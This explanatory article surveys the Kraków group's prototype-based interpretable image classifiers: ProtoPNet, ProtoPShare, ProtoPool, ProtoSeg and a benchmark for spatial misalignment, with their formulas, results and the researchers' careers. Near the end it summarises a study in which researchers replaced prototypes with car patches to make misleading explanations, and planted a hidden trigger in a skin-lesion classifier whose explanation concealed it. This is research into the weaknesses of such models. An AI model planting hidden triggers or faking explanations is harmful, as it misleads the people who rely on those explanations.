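# Bartosz Zieliński's students and collaborators in Kraków and their work on prototype-based neural networks

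## The Kraków group and the network it built on

A prototype-based neural network classifies an image by comparing pieces of it with learned examples, called prototypes. Given a photograph of a bird, the network outputs the species and the basis for that classification, a patch of the photograph beside the matching patch of a training image. Since 2020, computer scientists at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków, Poland, have published a long series of such classifiers. Bartosz Zieliński, an associate professor there, co-wrote many of them. The other recurring co-authors are Dawid Rymarczyk, Mikołaj Sacha, Mateusz Pach, Łukasz Struski and Jacek Tabor. They started from ProtoPNet, the prototypical part network, which Chen, Li and colleagues developed mostly at Duke University and presented in *This Looks Like That* (2018).

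An ordinary deep classifier turns pixels into a label through millions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why an image got its label. A post-hoc explanation is computed from the finished network, for example as a heat map of the pixels that most affected its output. Chen and colleagues object that such methods do not explain how the network reached its decision. In a self-explainable model, the explanation is part of the computation. ProtoPNet is self-explainable because the match between two patches is a term in the sum that decides the class.

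### Who worked where

Zieliński came to explainable AI from medical imaging. His master's thesis (Jagiellonian University, 2007) was on automatically detecting narrowed finger joints in hand X-rays, and his doctorate (Polish Academy of Sciences, 2012) was on rheumatoid lesions in the same kind of image. He completed his habilitation, the Polish qualification above the doctorate, at the Wrocław University of Science and Technology in 2022 with a thesis on explainable machine learning in biomedicine. This history comes from the slides of his March 2023 talk, *Interpretable Deep Learning with Prototypical Part*. His Jagiellonian University staff record, *dr hab. Bartosz Zieliński, prof. UJ*, lists papers from the years between his doctorate and habilitation on bacterial colonies, missing data and the use of topology to describe images. He led a grant on this last subject from 2016 to 2020. The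 first prototype paper in the record dates from 2021.

At the time of the talk, Zieliński was a professor in Kraków, led a research team at IDEAS NCBR, a state-funded AI centre in Warsaw, and worked as a computer vision expert for Ardigen, a biotech company. Three years later, *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel et al., 2026), a prototype paper he co-wrote, listed only the Jagiellonian University as his affiliation, but listed both the university and Ardigen for Rymarczyk. Zieliński may or may not have left Ardigen, since an affiliation shows only where an author did the work for that paper.

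Tabor leads Jagiellonian University's Group of Machine Learning Research (GMUM), a larger group in which prototypes were one line of work. He trained as a mathematician and received his doctorate in 2000. The university lists his interests as generative models, density estimation and image processing. Among the senior people in a university project that Tabor heads, it describes only Zieliński as working on interpretable machine learning. It describes Marek Śmieja, Marcin Mazur and Przemysław Spurek mainly as specialists in generative models and related methods.

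### How ProtoPNet works

Chen and colleagues trained their main example on CUB-200-2011, a standard benchmark of photographs of 200 bird species. Each photograph, 224 by 224 pixels, passes through the backbone, a convolutional network that has already learned general visual features from the large ImageNet collection, and then through two small added layers. The result is a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell holds a feature vector, a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers that encodes the visual features around that part of the picture.

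A prototype is a vector of the same length. There are ten for each species, 2,000 in all, and the network computes the squared distance d² between every prototype and every one of the 49 cells. It then converts distance into similarity:

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The logarithm is natural, and ε is a small positive constant that keeps the result finite when the distance is zero. With ε near zero, a d² of 0.1 gives a similarity of about 2.40, a d² of 1 gives 0.69 and a d² of 10 gives 0.10. The score rises steeply for close matches, and a prototype unlike anything in the photograph adds almost nothing. In the example that Chen and colleagues illustrate, a clay-coloured sparrow, the prototype for that species' head scored 3.954 and the prototype for a Brewer's sparrow's head scored 1.447. Those scores correspond to squared distances of roughly 0.02 and 0.31.

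The 49 similarities of one prototype form its activation map, which the user sees as a heat map enlarged to the size of the photograph. The network bases its decision on only the highest of the 49 values, because a sparrow's head counts wherever it appears in the picture. For each species, the last layer multiplies the 2,000 maxima by weights and adds the results. A standard function (softmax) then turns the totals into probabilities. A reader can check each term of the sum by looking at the image patch, the prototype, their similarity score and the weight.

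Training has three stages. The first trains the backbone and the prototypes together while keeping the last layer's weights fixed at 1 between a prototype and its own species and at −0.5 between it and every other species. The loss adds two terms to the usual penalty for wrong answers. A cluster cost pulls at least one patch of each training image towards a prototype of the image's species, and a separation cost pushes patches away from the prototypes of other species.

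At this point a prototype is still only a point in feature space, with no corresponding picture. The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest feature vector from a training image of the same class. Each prototype is then the backbone's encoding of a patch of a real image, and that patch can be shown as its picture. Moving the prototypes could make the classifier less accurate, but Chen and colleagues prove that if each prototype moves only a little, the score of the correct class can fall only by a bounded amount. The third stage adjusts only the last layer's weights. The whole procedure requires a species label for each image but no annotation of parts such as beaks or wings, although Chen and colleagues did crop each bird picture to the animal.

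A person can follow the sum, but the distances in it come from the backbone, which is as opaque as any other network. The backbone may place two patches close together for a reason that nobody would guess from looking at them. Sacha and Pach later studied the gap between what a prototype responds to and what its picture seems to show.

In his slides, Zieliński names two limits of ProtoPNet as the starting point of the Kraków work. The first is that each prototype belongs to only one class, so the number of prototypes grows with the number of classes. Stanford Cars, the other standard test set, has 196 car models and needs 1,960 prototypes at ten per class, even though many of the models share a wheel or a headlamp. The second is that similar prototypes of different classes can lie far apart in feature space. In his example, two car models may have fenders that a person would call alike, but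 the network places them far apart.

That second limit follows from the training objective. Chen and colleagues wanted a prototype to capture what is characteristic of its class and absent from the others, so both the separation cost and the weight of −0.5 penalise a fender that matches the wrong car. This makes sense for telling classes apart, but it makes the explanations misleading, because the distances no longer track what looks alike to a person and the model cannot show what two classes have in common.

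The presentation then describes three fixes. ProtoPShare merges prototypes that respond similarly to the training images, ProtoPool learns during training which classes should share a prototype, and ProtoSeg applies the idea to segmentation, where a model labels every pixel. The group's publication list also includes ProtoMIL, which the presentation omits. This 2022 paper applied prototypical parts to microscope slides and is much closer to the medical work Zieliński started with. For future work, he listed counterfactual examples, personalised visualisation of prototypes, interactive learning, and deep learning that is both "sustainable and interpretable".

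### Shared papers and grants

Joint papers and grants linked the researchers who worked with Tabor and Zieliński. The university credits ProtoPool to Rymarczyk, Struski, Michał Górszczak, Koryna Lewandowska, Tabor and Zieliński, and four of the six (Rymarczyk, Struski, Tabor and Zieliński) wrote together again in 2023 on a method for medical images. Rymarczyk was also a co-investigator on projects under both professors. These included three led by Tabor, none with a title that mentions explanation, on bio-inspired neural networks (2020–2023), self-organising neural graphs (2022–2025) and meta-learning (2024–2027).

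The central one of Zieliński's own grants is an Opus project grant from Poland's National Science Centre (NCN), which ran from 27 June 2023 to 26 June 2026. NCN's public summary, *Interpretable and sustainable artificial intelligence with intuitive explanations*, lists four aims. The project would develop numerical measures of interpretability that avoid the cost of testing on people, more exact visualisations, models that judge similarity as people do (so that two kinds of sparrow count as closer to each other than two kinds of albatross), and interpretable models that learn new classes without forgetting old ones. Papers from 2023 and 2024 match two of these aims: ICICLE deals with forgetting, and a benchmark for "spatial misalignment" supplies numerical measures.

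The other large grant, First Team from the Foundation for Polish Science, runs from 2024 to 2028 and is titled "Interpretable and interactive multimodal search in the drug discovery process". It also funded ProtoQuant, whose experiments use datasets of birds, cars, dogs and flowers, as well as ImageNet, but no drug data. The titles of this group's grants therefore only loosely describe the research they funded.

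### IDEAS NCBR and active visual exploration

In the years when the prototype papers multiplied, Zieliński led a team at IDEAS NCBR called "sustainable computer vision for autonomous machines", a name that describes its work better than "prototype research" would. The centre did have some connection to the prototype work, since Bartłomiej Twardowski, a co-author of ICICLE, also led a team in Warsaw. In June 2024 IDEAS NCBR (2024) announced that Zieliński had won PLN 990,600 for a project with the same name as his team, intended for drones that watch for poachers and forest fires. The project summary, NCN's *Sustainable computer vision for autonomous machines*, covers event cameras, small computing budgets and models that adapt quickly to new surroundings, but does not mention prototypes. Jeziorek, in *Kamil Jeziorek*, a personal page, describes an internship in the team working on event cameras.

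The summary devotes the most space to active visual exploration, in which a model sees only part of a scene at a time and has to choose where to look next. This is Adam Pardyl's subject. He is a doctoral student of Zieliński's, according to his IDEAS NCBR staff profile, *Adam Pardyl*, although in August 2023 IDEAS NCBR (2023) listed him in Tomasz Trzciński's team. His Jagiellonian University publication list, *mgr Adam Pardyl*, contains one paper with prototypes in its title, ProtoMIL, followed by work on exploration.

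*Active Visual Exploration Based on Attention-Map Entropy* (2023), which Pardyl wrote with Zieliński, Trzciński and others, uses the model's uncertainty to pick the next glimpse, aiming for the one expected to add the most information. *AdaGlimpse*, a 2024 conference paper by Pardyl, Wronka and colleagues, lets the model choose the size of each glimpse as well as its position. NCN also gave Pardyl his own grant for this research.

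In *FlySearch*, Pardyl, Matuszek and colleagues (2025) moved the problem into a video-game engine. A vision-language model, which takes in images and text and replies in text, steers a simulated drone over a city or a forest to find an object such as a red pickup truck. In the easier city scenarios, where the target is in view from the start, untrained people succeeded in 67 per cent of attempts and the best model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, in about 42 per cent. When the target could be hidden at the start, people still found it 61 per cent of the time, but no model managed more than 6.5 per cent. People searched along the streets, while the models mostly wandered. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to how current ones would perform. For the history of the Kraków group, the topic matters more than the scores because this research is on search and navigation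 and doesn't use prototypes.

Zieliński seems to have left the centre between mid-2024 and mid-2025, judging by his affiliations in the same papers. *AdaGlimpse* lists him at both IDEAS NCBR and the Jagiellonian University. *FlySearch*, from June 2025, lists him only at the university, though it still credits the drone grant and lists Pardyl at IDEAS NCBR. No public record of the exact date or his reasons has turned up.

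In June 2024 a new head replaced Piotr Sankowski, the computer scientist who had first proposed IDEAS NCBR, and mass resignations followed, according to TVP World's *Poland to form new AI institute after outcry*. It is unknown whether Zieliński's departure was related. Akces NCBR absorbed the company on 12 December 2025. IDEAS NCBR states in its closing notice that it has ceased operations and that Akces NCBR reports no connection between that business and the similarly named IDEAS Research Institute.

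That institute is the government's replacement, with Sankowski as director. Its job notice, Instytut Badawczy IDEAS's *Konkurs na stanowisko naukowe* (2026), shows that it was recruiting in Warsaw in July 2026. Sektor 3.0's *prof. dr hab. inż. Tomasz Trzciński* lists Trzciński as its director of research and development. Zieliński does not seem to have followed them, since his entry in a European network of AI researchers, ELLIS's *Bartosz Zieliński*, lists only the Jagiellonian University. Pardyl's last documented affiliations, in *FlySearch*, are the Warsaw centre and the university's doctoral school, and no record of a post after the centre closed has been found.

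## Dawid Rymarczyk: prototypes shared between classes

Dawid Rymarczyk is the first author of ProtoPShare and ProtoPool, which both change ProtoPNet to let several classes use the same prototype. For example, if Henslow's sparrow and Lincoln's sparrow share one prototype for an eye, a user has fewer patches to study and can see a feature the two species have in common.

### ProtoPShare: merging after training

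*ProtoPShare* (Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues, 2020) starts with a trained ProtoPNet that has ten prototypes per class and removes prototypes in rounds. Each round compares all pairs of prototypes and selects the most similar few per cent. For each selected pair, the algorithm deletes one prototype, assigns the other to both classes, and adds the deleted prototype's last-layer weights to those of the remaining one. It then retrains the last layer for 25 iterations before the next round.

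The method depends on how it picks the pairs. Distance in feature space is a poor guide, because ProtoPNet's training has already driven lookalike prototypes of different classes apart. Rymarczyk and his co-authors compare how two prototypes, p and p̃, respond to the training images:

similarity(p, p̃) = 1 / Σₓ (g(x, p) − g(x, p̃))²

Here g(x, p) is the highest score that prototype p reaches anywhere in image x, and the sum runs over all training images. Suppose p scores 3.0, 0.2 and 0.1 on three images. If a second prototype scores 2.8, 0.3 and 0.1 on the same images, the squared differences add up to 0.05, so the similarity is 20. If it scores 0.2, 3.0 and 0.1 instead, they add up to 15.68, and the similarity is about 0.06.

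The formula uses how strongly a prototype matches an image but ignores where it matches. Two prototypes could therefore be scored as similar even if they represent different parts of the same birds, such as a red crown and a black wing that always occur together. The merges shown in the paper look sensible, though. In one, eighteen prototypes from seventeen species became a single prototype for a belly brighter than the wings.

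Rymarczyk and colleagues also prove that each merged prototype can shift a class's total score by at most log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)), where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how close a prototype must be to its replacement. This bound is between 0.69 and 0.81 per prototype, and a prediction cannot change if its lead over the runner-up exceeds the possible shifts of both classes combined. But the proof requires the distance between the two prototypes in feature space to be less than 0.42 times the distance from the deleted prototype to its nearest training patch. The guarantee therefore does not cover merges of prototypes that look alike but are far apart in that space, which the activation measure is designed to find and which are what is new about the method.

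Experiments on CUB-200-2011 support those merges. With ResNet-34 as the backbone, merging reduced 2,000 prototypes to 400 and gave an accuracy of 74.7 per cent. Of two networks trained with only 400 prototypes from the start, a ProtoPNet with two per species reached 72.6 per cent, and a network that shared them among all species reached 68.3. With DenseNet-121 as the backbone and 1,000 prototypes, the gap was much wider: merging gave 74.7 per cent, the ProtoPNet 46.2 and the sharing network 37.6. With ResNet-34, adjusting the prototypes as well as the last layer between rounds of merging cut the accuracy to 65.9 per cent, and adjusting the whole network cut it to 63.6.

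ProtoPNet already had a pruning step, which deletes prototypes whose nearest training patches come from a mixture of classes, on the assumption that these prototypes show background. Rymarczyk and his co-authors examined the deleted prototypes and found that about 30 per cent showed meaningful parts of the bird or car. A prototype of a feature that many species share will naturally have nearest patches from many species, so this pruning can delete prototypes that sharing would keep.

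In the user study, 57 people each answered five questions about which of two pairs of prototypes was more consistent in meaning. One pair was chosen by the activation measure and the other by distance in feature space. Of the 285 answers, 195 favoured the activation measure, 61 favoured distance and 29 were undecided. This is good support for the way ProtoPShare chooses which prototypes to merge. The study did not test whether people understand the finished classifier better than they understand ProtoPNet.

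Sharing also makes it possible to map the classes, with stronger links between classes that share more prototypes. For example, the Audi S5 Coupe shares four prototypes with the Audi S5 Convertible and none with the Acura RL Sedan.

### ProtoPool: sharing learned during training

ProtoPShare needs a fully trained ProtoPNet before it can merge prototypes. Experiments with ProtoPShare had shown that connecting every prototype to every class from the start instead gave poor accuracy and explanations that no longer singled anything out. Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment*, introduced ProtoPool, a model that learns during training which classes should share which prototypes. They presented it at a computer vision conference in 2022.

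ProtoPool has a common pool of 202 prototypes for the 200 bird species. Each species has ten slots, and each slot contains 202 probabilities, one for each prototype, which all start at about 0.005. A slot's score for an image is the average of the prototypes' scores, weighted by these probabilities. Because the probabilities are adjustable, the network can learn which prototypes to assign to each species along with everything else.

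By the end of training each slot has to settle on one prototype, since a user could make nothing of a blend of 202 patches. ProtoPool achieves this with a known technique called Gumbel-Softmax:

yᵢ = exp((qᵢ + ηᵢ)/τ) / Σₘ exp((qₘ + ηₘ)/τ)

In this formula, qᵢ is the slot's learned value for prototype i, ηᵢ is random noise, yᵢ is the resulting probability and τ is a setting called the temperature. With three prototypes whose values are 2, 1 and 0, and no noise, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At a temperature of 0.1, the first prototype's probability is more than 0.999. ProtoPool lowers the temperature from 1 to 0.001 over 30 passes through the training data, so that each slot starts with its probability spread across prototypes and ends with nearly all of it on one. For testing, any probability above 0.5 becomes 1 and the rest become 0.

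Nothing so far stops a species from filling all ten slots with the same prototype. An extra term in the loss, the orthogonality loss, penalises this:

L = Σ ⟨qᵢ, qⱼ⟩ / (‖qᵢ‖ ‖qⱼ‖), summed over all pairs of slots i < j of a class

Here qᵢ is the list of probabilities in slot i. Each term is 1 if the two slots have been assigned the same prototype and 0 if they have been assigned different ones.

Removing either device lowered accuracy. In tests with a ResNet-50 backbone, the full model reached 85.5 per cent on the birds and 88.9 per cent on Stanford Cars. Without the orthogonality loss, the figures fell to 82.4 and 86.8, and with an ordinary softmax in place of Gumbel-Softmax, they fell to 80.3 and 64.5. With both changes, accuracy on the cars fell to 30.8 per cent.

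ProtoPool removes the merging stage but keeps projection and the final adjustment of the last layer. During projection, a shared prototype can now take its picture from any of the classes that use it. ProtoPool also replaces the negative weights in ProtoPNet's initial last layer with 0, so a species' score rises with the features it has and doesn't fall because the bird resembles another species. Rymarczyk and colleagues contrast this with ProtoTree, a decision tree of prototypes by Nauta and colleagues, which can classify a bird as a sparrow because it lacks red feathers, a long beak and wide wings, even though many other species lack them too.

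### Focal similarity

ProtoPool's other change concerns what a prototype responds to. Because ProtoPNet counts only the highest activation, a prototype for plain sky can score well even though it matches half the picture. Focal similarity subtracts the average activation from the highest:

focal similarity = maximum activation − mean activation

In the paper's example, a prototype for a black-and-white striped wing has a maximum similarity of 6.10 and a mean of 0.52, so its score is 5.58. A background prototype with the same maximum and a mean of 5 would score 1.10. Because focal similarity subtracts the mean, training passes corrections back through every cell of the grid, rather than only the best-matching one as in ProtoPNet, and so pushes down weak matches across the rest of the image.

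To find out whether people notice the difference, Rymarczyk and his co-authors hired 40 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker saw 60 training images overlaid with an activation map and rated how salient the highlighted feature was, from 1 to 5. Across the 2,400 answers, the mean rating was 3.66 for ProtoPool, 2.87 for ProtoTree and 2.85 for ProtoPool without focal similarity. ProtoPool's lead over ProtoTree came mostly from the bird images, where the means calculated from the published counts are 3.86 for ProtoPool and 2.50 for ProtoTree. For the car images, they are 3.47 and 3.23.

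Removing focal similarity barely lowered accuracy, from 85.5 to 85.3 per cent on the birds and from 88.9 to 88.8 on the cars. Focal similarity therefore benefits only the explanations, and the evidence that it does so is the rating study. A high rating means that the map picked out something conspicuous, but it does not show that the worker could tell which property of the patch, such as its colour or shape, the network had matched.

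### How accurate ProtoPool is

Rymarczyk and colleagues compared ProtoPool with earlier models on both standard test sets. All figures below are for ResNet-34. TesNet, by Wang and colleagues, keeps separate prototypes for each class and forces them to differ from one another.

| Model | Prototypes, birds | Accuracy, birds | Prototypes, cars | Accuracy, cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPool | 202 | 80.3% | 195 | 89.3% |
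| ProtoPShare | 400 | 74.7% | 480 | 86.4% |
| ProtoPNet | 1,655 | 79.5% | 1,960 | 86.1% |
| TesNet | 2,000 | 82.7% | 1,960 | 92.6% |

ProtoPShare used fewer prototypes than ProtoPNet, but its accuracy on the birds was almost five percentage points lower. ProtoPool used half as many prototypes as ProtoPShare and was still slightly more accurate than the full ProtoPNet. The gain depends on the backbone, however. With DenseNet-121, ProtoPool's accuracy on the birds was only 73.6 per cent, below both ProtoPShare (74.7) and ProtoPNet (79.2).

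Rymarczyk and his co-authors also write that ProtoPool surpasses TesNet on the birds, but TesNet scored higher every time the two used the same backbone. ProtoPool did better as an ensemble, a set of networks that decide together. Five ProtoPools reached 87.6 per cent, and five TesNets reached 86.2. The single ProtoPool that scored 85.5 per cent had a backbone pretrained on iNaturalist, a collection of species photographs, and the paper gives no TesNet result for that backbone. Ensembles also lose part of the benefit of sharing prototypes, since the user has to follow five explanations at once. Rymarczyk and his co-authors recommend them only to people who put accuracy before interpretability.

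Adding more prototypes would not close the gap, because accuracy levelled off at about 200 prototypes and ten slots per class. In the paper's supplement, Rymarczyk and his coauthors guess that this happens because the prototypes become entangled with one another. They also acknowledge that a prototype's meaning remains uncertain even after projection has linked it to an image.

It is less clear how much the classes share than the size of the pool suggests. Nine car models, mostly luxury cars but also the Fiat 500, shared one prototype, a convex tailgate. According to the paper, the average prototype belonged to 2.73 classes over five training runs on the cars. That is hard to reconcile with ten filled slots for each of 196 models, which would put the average near ten.

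### Tissue slides, molecules and new classes

Rymarczyk applied prototypes to medicine in *ProtoMIL* (Rymarczyk, Pardyl and colleagues, 2022). A scanned tissue slide is so large that software cuts it into many small patches, but the diagnosis applies to the whole slide. Learning from such bags of unlabelled pieces is called multiple instance learning. In an earlier paper on it, Rymarczyk, Adriana Borowa, Tabor and Zieliński used attention, a learned weighting of the patches, to account for how patches relate to each other. ProtoMIL combines attention with prototypes, so a user can see why a particular slide got its diagnosis and what typifies each diagnosis in general. Samek (2023), reviewing Rymarczyk's doctoral thesis in *Report for the Dissertation “Interpretable Deep Learning with Prototypical Parts”*, wrote that the method proved effective on three sets of tissue slides.

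ProGReST, which Rymarczyk wrote with Daniel Dobrowolski and Tomasz Danel, predicts properties of molecules. It takes a graph of atoms and bonds as input and outputs a number instead of a class. Its prototypes are pieces of molecules arranged in a decision tree. Projection takes a lot of computation here, and Morawiecki (2023), in another review of the thesis, *Recenzja rozprawy doktorskiej*, describes the main practical result as a substitute called proxy projection, which lets large models train in an acceptable time. Neither Zieliński nor Tabor is a co-author, so Rymarczyk was by then developing the idea outside the original team.

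ICICLE (2023) is about a network that learns classes in stages. Training on new classes alters the backbone, and an old prototype may then match a different part of the image even when the predicted species is still correct. ICICLE aims to preserve the explanations for earlier classes as well as the predictions. Rymarczyk wrote it with Zieliński, Bartłomiej Twardowski and Joost van de Weijer, whose research group in Barcelona he had joined for an internship.

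### The thesis and its reviewers

Rymarczyk's doctoral thesis consists of an introduction and five papers: ProtoPShare, ProtoPool, ProGReST, ProtoMIL and the earlier paper on attention. The doctoral procedure opened on 6 June 2023 and closed on 25 April 2024, according to Jagiellonian University's staff record, *dr inż. Dawid Rymarczyk*. His supervisor's name does not appear in that record or in the three reviews. Zieliński co-wrote four of the five papers and Tabor three, so either could plausibly have been the supervisor.

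All three reviewers recommended the thesis for distinction. Wojciech Samek, who works on explainable AI at the Technical University of Berlin, called it excellent and praised its focus on practical limits of earlier models, such as the number of prototypes and the lack of sharing. His main complaint was that the thesis does not discuss future work or the limitations of its own methods. The supplement to ProtoPool has a page on limitations, but the supplement was not part of the thesis, as Woźniak (2023) noted in *Recenzja rozprawy doktorskiej* when looking for details of the user study.

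Michał Woźniak, of the Wrocław University of Science and Technology, was more critical of the framing. The stated aim of the thesis is that prototypes and attention make it possible to propose more transparent and trustworthy systems. Woźniak objected that such an aim is always met, and that Rymarczyk should have specified the measurable properties by which the new methods would improve on the old. He also found the experimental protocol unclear in many of the papers, and asked why Rymarczyk had reported standard deviations for some experiments but not used statistical tests. The criticism about tests is fair for the accuracy tables but applies less to ProtoPool's user study. The supplement reports a Mann–Whitney test, a standard comparison of two sets of ratings, in which ProtoPool's lead over both alternatives was very unlikely to be due to chance.

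Woźniak also wanted objective measures of explanation quality, a gap that Rymarczyk's later work with Sacha addressed. Morawiecki, of the Polish Academy of Sciences, made the smaller request for a fuller description of the prototype layer, the part of ProtoPNet that most of the thesis builds on.

### Ardigen and the university

Rymarczyk has worked in industry throughout his research. He joined the biotech company Ardigen in 2017, three years before the ProtoPShare preprint, and is now its Director of AI Solutions, according to Ardigen's *Dawid Rymarczyk, PhD*. His specialities there include microscope images of cells, digital pathology and models that combine images with chemical structures or clinical data. ProtoPShare and ProtoPool list him and Zieliński at both Ardigen and the university.

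Rymarczyk led his own grant at the university from February 2023 to February 2025. His proposal, *Improving interpretability properties of prototypical parts-based deep neural networks*, aimed to share prototypes between classes from the beginning of training and to show users how prototypes are arranged in space. ProtoPool had achieved this sharing more than a year before the grant began. An earlier small grant, listed on his website, supported work in 2021 and 2022 on neural networks and the human cognitive system. That subject also appears in the ProtoPool paper, whose co-author Koryna Lewandowska works in a department of cognitive neuroscience.

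The Jagiellonian University record lists Rymarczyk in the Department of Applied Computer Science but gives no job title. It includes 22 publications up to 2025, the latest on machine unlearning, the removal of learned information from a trained network.

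## Mikołaj Sacha and Mateusz Pach: what a prototype shows the user

ProtoPShare and ProtoPool reduced the number of prototypes a user has to study. Mikołaj Sacha and Mateusz Pach, who both wrote with Rymarczyk, Tabor and Zieliński in Kraków, studied whether a person can tell from a prototype's picture what the network is responding to. Sacha's papers mostly examine where in the image the response comes from, and Pach's which property of the patch causes it.

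### ProtoSeg: prototypes for every pixel

*ProtoSeg* (Sacha, Rymarczyk and colleagues, 2023) adapts ProtoPNet to segmentation, where each pixel gets a label such as road, car or person. ProtoPNet uses only a prototype's best match in the image, while ProtoSeg uses the same similarity score at every cell of the backbone's grid. It turns each cell's scores into class probabilities and enlarges the resulting map to the size of the image. A user can look up which prototype matched a given area, such as the wheels or windows of a bus.

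Each class has ten prototypes, and without a further constraint they tend to respond to the same area. Sacha and his co-authors therefore dropped ProtoPNet's cluster and separation costs and added a diversity loss. For each prototype, it takes the distances to all the cells that belong to the prototype's class and converts them into a probability distribution over those cells. It then compares each pair of distributions, U and V:

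D(U, V) = ½ KL(U‖V) + ½ KL(V‖U)

diversity loss = average of exp(−D) over all pairs

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Two identical distributions have a D of 0 and add 1 to the average. If a class covers only two cells and the distributions are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), D is about 1.76 and the pair adds 0.17. Minimising the loss pushes the prototypes of a class towards different parts of the object.

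The loss worked as intended on both main test sets, Pascal VOC 2012 (everyday photographs) and Cityscapes (street scenes). The average overlap between the areas that two prototypes of a class highlighted fell from 48 to 27 per cent on Pascal and from 58 to 24 per cent on Cityscapes. The usual segmentation score also rose, from 69.6 to 72.1 per cent on Pascal and from 61.6 to 67.2 per cent on Cityscapes. This score is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the area they cover together and averaged over the classes.

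ProtoSeg was less accurate than DeepLabv2, the ordinary segmentation network it builds on. ProtoSeg scored 72.9 per cent on the Pascal test images and 67.0 on Cityscapes, compared with 79.7 and 70.4 for DeepLabv2. The gap of almost seven points on Pascal is large, though Sacha and colleagues call the accuracy comparable in their abstract. When both networks started from weights pretrained on the same image collection, the gaps were 11 and 14 points.

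Some prototypes were more informative to a viewer than others. Among the cat prototypes, one responded to the nose and another to the rim of the mouth, but a third followed the outline of the whole animal. The diversity loss can make prototypes respond in different places, but it doesn't ensure that each one matches a part a person would name.

### Pixels outside the patch

The match between an image and a prototype can depend on a much larger area than the patch a prototype network highlights, so the highlighting can mislead the user. The network computes similarity from feature vectors at the end of the backbone, after many layers have each mixed information from neighbouring places. For example, a bird's head may match a prototype partly because of the leaves behind it.

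Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, call this spatial misalignment and measure it by altering test photographs. For each photograph, they find the prototype with the strongest response and draw the usual box around the most active tenth of its activation map. An algorithm then changes only the pixels outside the box, in 40 small steps, to weaken the response as much as possible. If the response depended only on the pixels inside the box, it would stay the same.

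The benchmark reports four numbers. Location change is the fraction of the old and new boxes' combined area that lies in only one of them. Activation change is the percentage by which the prototype's highest score falls. Rank change is the number of additional prototypes of other classes that now respond more strongly than the original one. The fourth number is the loss of accuracy. The results below are for CUB-200-2011 with a ResNet-34 backbone.

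| Model | Location change | Activation change | Rank change | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0% | 23.7% | 13.5 | 76.4%, 68.2% |
| ProtoPNet with masking | 16.7% | 5.0% | 1.8 | 78.6%, 77.0% |
| ProtoPNet with masking and alignment loss | 8.5% | 1.7% | 1.6 | 76.5%, 74.0% |
| ProtoPool | 31.8% | 11.2% | 4.5 | 80.8%, 76.0% |
| TesNet | 16.0% | 3.4% | 2.9 | 81.6%, 75.8% |

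ProtoPNet's strongest prototype lost almost a quarter of its activation even though the patch that supposedly explained it was unchanged. ProtoPool's boxes moved even more. Workers had rated ProtoPool's highlighted features as more salient than ProtoTree's, but a salient patch can still misrepresent what the network used.

The second and third rows of the table show the remedy, which has two parts. Masking covers random rectangles in half the training images with grey or noise, so the network learns to rely on smaller areas. The alignment loss passes each image through the network twice, the second time with everything outside the highlighted area blanked out, and penalises any difference between the two activation maps. The second pass makes training take about 40 per cent longer. Sacha and colleagues present the combination as the best version for ProtoPNet, but masking alone achieved most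 of the gain in activation and rank and gave the highest accuracy. ProtoPool barely improved with either.

The algorithm searches for the most damaging changes, so the figures are for a worst case, and an ordinary change of background would probably have a smaller effect. The benchmark also tests only where in the image a response comes from, so a perfectly aligned prototype could still be responding to the colour of a patch when the user thinks it is responding to the shape.

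Rymarczyk co-wrote the benchmark, which was public in August 2023. Woźniak's review, which complained that Rymarczyk's thesis lacked objective metrics, is dated 17 September, so the benchmark was not a response to it. Only the conference version, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2024), came after the review. The objection was still fair, since the thesis did not include the benchmark.

### Synthetic birds and car prototypes

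Any such metric depends on how the evaluator draws the explanation. FunnyBirds is a benchmark of computer-generated birds from 50 classes, each a different combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. An evaluator can delete one part and see how far the network's score falls. The benchmark's creators used heat maps for the post-hoc methods they tested but evenly filled boxes for ProtoPNet. In *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks* (2024), Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński replaced the boxes with the sum of the prototypes' activation maps.

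The measure that changed most was single deletion. It compares the explanation's ranking of the parts with their ranking by actual effect on the score, where 0.5 means no relation and 1 means full agreement. Opłatek and colleagues first reported a rise from 0.24 with boxes to 0.73 with activation maps. They then found an error in the FunnyBirds code, and correcting it raised the result to 0.75 for boxes and 0.83 for activation maps. They write that their conclusions hold. Activation maps do still score higher, but most of the original improvement came from the error. Three of the four measures of completeness fell slightly with activation maps. They attribute this to the boxes' tendency to mark too many parts as important, which had inflated the earlier scores.

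In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), two researchers in Warsaw, attacked prototype networks more directly. They replaced the prototypes in ProtoViT, a recent prototype network that classifies birds, with patches from photographs of cars. In one of the resulting explanations, the strongest evidence for a least auklet was the similarity of its eye to a headlight. With the best of three backbones, the network still identified 85.7 per cent of the birds, compared with 87.2 per cent with bird prototypes. With the smallest backbone, accuracy fell more, from 84.5 to 77.8 per cent.

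Baniecki and Biecek conclude that these networks only look interpretable, because people who see a plausible match supply the reason themselves. They also planted a hidden trigger in a skin-lesion classifier based on PIP-Net, a prototype network by Nauta and colleagues. The trigger changed the diagnosis in about 85 per cent of cases, and they could make the explanation conceal it.

Both attacks require full access to the model, and neither targeted a network from Kraków. But ProtoPShare and ProtoPool use projection, the step that the car attack exploits. A developer who isn't trying to deceive anyone will use bird patches to explain how the network classifies birds. Even then, the network's accuracy is no evidence that it responds to the same features a viewer notices in a patch.

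### LucidPPN: separating colour from shape

Many of the car matches seem to depend on colour, with blue feathers matched to blue bodywork. A patch of a bird's belly has a colour, a shape and a texture, and a standard prototype doesn't show the user which of them counted. Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues had worked on this ambiguity a year earlier in *LucidPPN* (2024, published at ICLR 2025), which divides the network into two branches.

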